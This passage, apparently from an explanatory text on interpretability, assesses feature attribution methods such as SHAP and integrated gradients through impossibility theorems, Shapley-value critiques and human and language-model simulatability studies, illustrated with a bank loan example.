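Testers can also compare methods with one another. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For any single question about the model, at least some of those rankings must be poor answers. But even agreement between methods would be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because many methods use the same gradients or baseline and could share their errors.

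Some errors come from estimation. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with the exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases from six small datasets with six to ten features each. The software ranked all the features correctly in only 3.5% of cases, and put more than eight pairs in the wrong order in about 30%. Some of these pairs may involve features with almost equal Shapley values, whose order hardly matters.

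Better estimation would not remove every conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For example, two of the bank's training runs could produce equally accurate models, one using income and the other payslips. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and payslips first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. To resolve the conflict, the bank can give up completeness and report income and payslips as tied. It can also give up stability, which is reasonable if it only wants to explain the model it actually uses.

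*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For applicant (1,1,0), occlusion with the baseline (0,0,0) gives both income and guarantor a score of 0, since either one is enough for approval. Removing both together reverses the approval, so as a group they get a score of 1.

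### The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

People often use an attribution to predict the effect of a change, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that many popular methods can be no better than guessing for this purpose. The theorem applies to methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The first property is completeness, which here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The second is a form of linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

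The main idea needs only one feature. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 a year and the baseline is an income of 0. Two models score incomes as follows:

- Model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 at 50,000 and keeps rising.
- Model B's score rises from 0 to 2 at 40,000, then falls by 0.1 for every further 1,000, so it is back to 1 at 50,000 and keeps falling.

By completeness, income gets an attribution of 1 in both models. But a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, which might be used by a subsidised scheme for people on modest incomes. So one cannot tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

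The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in the relevant way near the applicant and follow a simple pattern of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

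Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Whatever rule they follow,

TPR + TNR ≤ 1

Here TPR is the lowest chance of recognising the first behaviour in any model that has it, and TNR is the corresponding chance for the second. Tossing a coin gives TPR + TNR = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no rule does better.

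This result concerns the worst case, which might not arise in real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether small changes to the feature affect the output much. Both methods performed close to guessing on both questions.

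Gradients and LIME could do better than guessing on simple tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is less worrying because each question was about a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

SHAP meets both of the requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't help the user answer the question. It is therefore misleading for Sarpong and Commey to summarise the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

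Several possibilities remain open:

- If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly.
- For a sufficiently small change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds.
- Further assumptions about the data or the training might rule out models like B.
- The user can ask the model directly by running it on many altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the last option when the others don't apply. To advise the applicant, the bank could run the model with, say, ten higher and ten lower incomes and look at the scores. This takes 20 runs for one feature, and the bank must first decide what it wants to know. The theorem doesn't cover the original loan model, whose inputs can only be 0 or 1.

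### Shapley values and sufficient reasons

Both minimal sufficient reasons for approving applicant (1,1,0) include the absence of a recent default, so every set of facts that guarantees the approval includes it. But with the baseline (0,0,0), that fact has a Shapley value of 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider such conflicts a fundamental flaw. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and argue that a measure of importance should give 0 to irrelevant features and only to those. They define Shapley values as SHAP does, by averaging over possible inputs instead of using a fixed baseline. Under this definition, the absence of a default gets 0.458, as calculated earlier, so this applicant is not a counterexample. The conflict arises in other cases, including one of their examples that fits a different bank.

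Suppose this bank approves existing customers if they have a guarantor, and everyone else if they have a steady income. It refuses a customer who has an income but no guarantor. The only minimal sufficient reason is being a customer without a guarantor, because the bank never considers a customer's income. Half of all possible applicants get a loan, so the Shapley values have to explain a fall from 0.5 to 0:

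| Fact | In a minimal sufficient reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| existing customer | yes | −0.25 |
| no guarantor | yes | −0.375 |
| steady income | no | +0.125 |

Income gets a positive value because the average includes people who are not customers, for whom income alone determines approval. The opposite error occurs for a customer who has both an income and a guarantor. Being a customer is part of one of the minimal reasons for approval but gets a value of 0, because its effects in different combinations cancel out.

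Huang and Marques-Silva also found functions of four features for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree for which the feature with the largest value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get larger values than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but does not establish how common such functions are.

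As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient reasons, with more weight on shorter reasons. For applicant (1,1,0), the absence of a default would rank first. But a program has to list the reasons to compute this ranking, and an applicant who meets all 30 conditions of the bank that requires 15 has more than 155 million reasons.

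The usual defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from sufficient reasons. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees a decision whatever the other facts are, while Shapley values divide the difference between this output and a reference output among the inputs. Neither applicant (1,1,0) nor the baseline (0,0,0) has a default, so default can't account for the difference between their outputs, and its correct Shapley value is 0.

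This works well for that applicant but less well for the refused customer. The value of 0.125 correctly reflects that learning someone's income raises their expected chance of approval if little else is known about them. But a customer who reads that income counted in their favour will probably think the bank considered it. The criticism therefore succeeds against the common practice of presenting Shapley values as a ranking of what mattered to a decision, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong as measures of how learning each input changes the expected output.

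### Predictions by people

Another way to judge an attribution is to test whether it helps people predict the model's output. In a typical experiment, one group studies examples of the model's decisions, another studies the same examples with explanations, and both predict new decisions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, credit Hase and Bansal with distinguishing two versions of the task. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

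The second version is a demanding test of attributions. A trainee who sees values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for applicant (1,1,0) might reasonably predict that a recent default would make no difference, although it would reverse the decision. The values are correct for their baseline, but they would make this trainee's prediction worse.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on tables and text. LIME helped people predict a model's decisions about tables, and explanations based on similar examples helped with counterfactual questions, but most other combinations of explanation and task had no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. In 2022, Colin and colleagues tested attributions for image classifiers with more than 1,000 people and found that the attributions' usefulness varied widely across three sets of images. These results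 suggest that a bank should test an explanation on its own task, with the people who will use it.

### Predictions by language models

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of the person. Poché and colleagues investigated whether it is a good substitute. They used six datasets of texts, such as film reviews and short biographies, each with a classifier whose outputs the language model had to predict. The language model usually saw 20 texts with the classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 others. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5.

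The explanations were attributions, written rationales, or lists of words describing the classifier's internal concepts. When the simulators could see the class names, none of the explanations helped much. Concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators by one to three percentage points. Attributions significantly raised the score of only one simulator, and rationales didn't reliably help any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, was the weakest and tended to do worse with explanations.

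The choice of attribution method hardly mattered either. Poché and colleagues used one of the simulators to compare ten methods, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. Methods can therefore disagree about individual predictions but score similarly on this test.

They think the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. Simulators that saw only the class names, without any examples or explanations, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are confusing for both. On one set of film reviews, simulators given only the class names labelled over 90% of the reviews correctly but agreed with the classifier on only about half. Telling a simulator to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

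Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. They may have contained little useful information. The explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge was less useful.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean, but an explanation can then score well merely by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline whose only "concepts" are the class names. In the bank example, this baseline would explain a decision of "Class_0" with the word "approve", which doesn't explain why the model approves anyone.

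With visible names, this baseline differed from no explanation by only 0.002, which was not significant. With hidden names, it beat no explanation by 0.138 on average and the best other concept method by 0.022. A high score with hidden names is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the classifier.

They make these recommendations for future tests:

- Include many cases that the classifier gets wrong.
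- Include a baseline that reveals the labels.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out their reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks without explanations, which makes the last recommendation especially important. For the bank, a suitable test would use a model with an unusual rule, such as refusing applicants with even account numbers. A simulator could not guess that rule from general knowledge of lending, so an explanation that reveals it should clearly improve the simulator's predictions.
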